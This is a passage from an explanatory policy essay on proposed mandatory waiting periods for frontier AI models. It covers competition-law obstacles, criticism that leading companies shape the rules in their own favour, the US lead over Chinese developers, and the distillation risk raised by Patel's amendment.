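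If rival companies agree to delay their products, competition authorities may treat the agreement as a cartel, even if the aim is safety. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. A law that imposes the same delay on every company avoids this problem because the companies don't have to agree on anything.

Competition law is a weaker tool against a developer that withholds its best model. An authority can sometimes order a dominant company to treat its customers equally, but a company that sells a model to no one isn't treating them unequally. Dominance would also be difficult to prove while customers divide their use among many developers. Authorities would have a clearer case against tiered access, for example if a developer sold a stronger model to one software company and refused it to that company's competitor.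 The developer could defend itself by showing that it applied the same security criteria to both.

### Rules written by the leading companies

Karpf doubts that Amodei should design these rules. He argues that Amodei's September proposals all benefit Anthropic because they would require its competitors to adopt practices it already follows. He cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who says the agency could enforce existing rules against AI companies much more aggressively.

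The criticism fits testing and auditing better than it fits the waiting period, which Amodei proposed two months later. Anthropic already tests its models, so a testing law would add little burden. But a 75-day wait would be a heavy burden for a company whose research depends so much on its own models, and Anthropic has accepted only a 14-day wait without a law. Anthropic can be sincere about its proposal even if it suits the company better than a cap on computing power or an order to release its models would.

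The details also deserve suspicion. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* criticises a proposal that sets a threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage and effectively lets only the Commerce Department stop a model. A high threshold leaves smaller harms to other laws, and companies can lobby a single agency more easily than several.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, rejects the charge that California's new bills would protect the leading companies, arguing that the bills' main restrictions apply only to those companies. That holds only if the thresholds are high enough to spare smaller rivals and are updated as falling training costs bring more developers above them.

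*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the reception of Amodei's plans outside Anthropic as chilly. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, which may help, but a federal law would still need the president's signature.

### Rivals abroad

American rules don't bind Chinese developers, and Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If a 75-day wait set American companies back two months a year and Chinese developers kept their pace, a six-month lead would last three years. If the wait set them back five months a year, the lead would last a little over 14 months.

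These figures probably overstate the danger, because Chinese developers have relied partly on copying American models, and slower progress in the United States would leave them less to copy. They could still use their own models to speed up research, so slower American progress would hold them back less as they came closer to the frontier.

Amodei would pair the wait with tighter controls on chip exports to China. He rejects a full pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland also considers the US lead short, but he would pause AI research now to show that the United States was serious about reaching an agreement with China. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the United States could slow down alone, so it probably needs such an agreement. If negotiations failed, he would resume research as slowly as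 possible.

Patel's amendment carries an extra risk because a foreign developer would get at least 90 days to distil each new model before the American company could use it to build a successor. Letting the public version refuse requests for frontier AI research would block the most direct use, but a rival could still copy the model's skill at ordinary programming. Defences against distillation would therefore matter more under Patel's rule than under a waiting period in which the developer could keep its model private.
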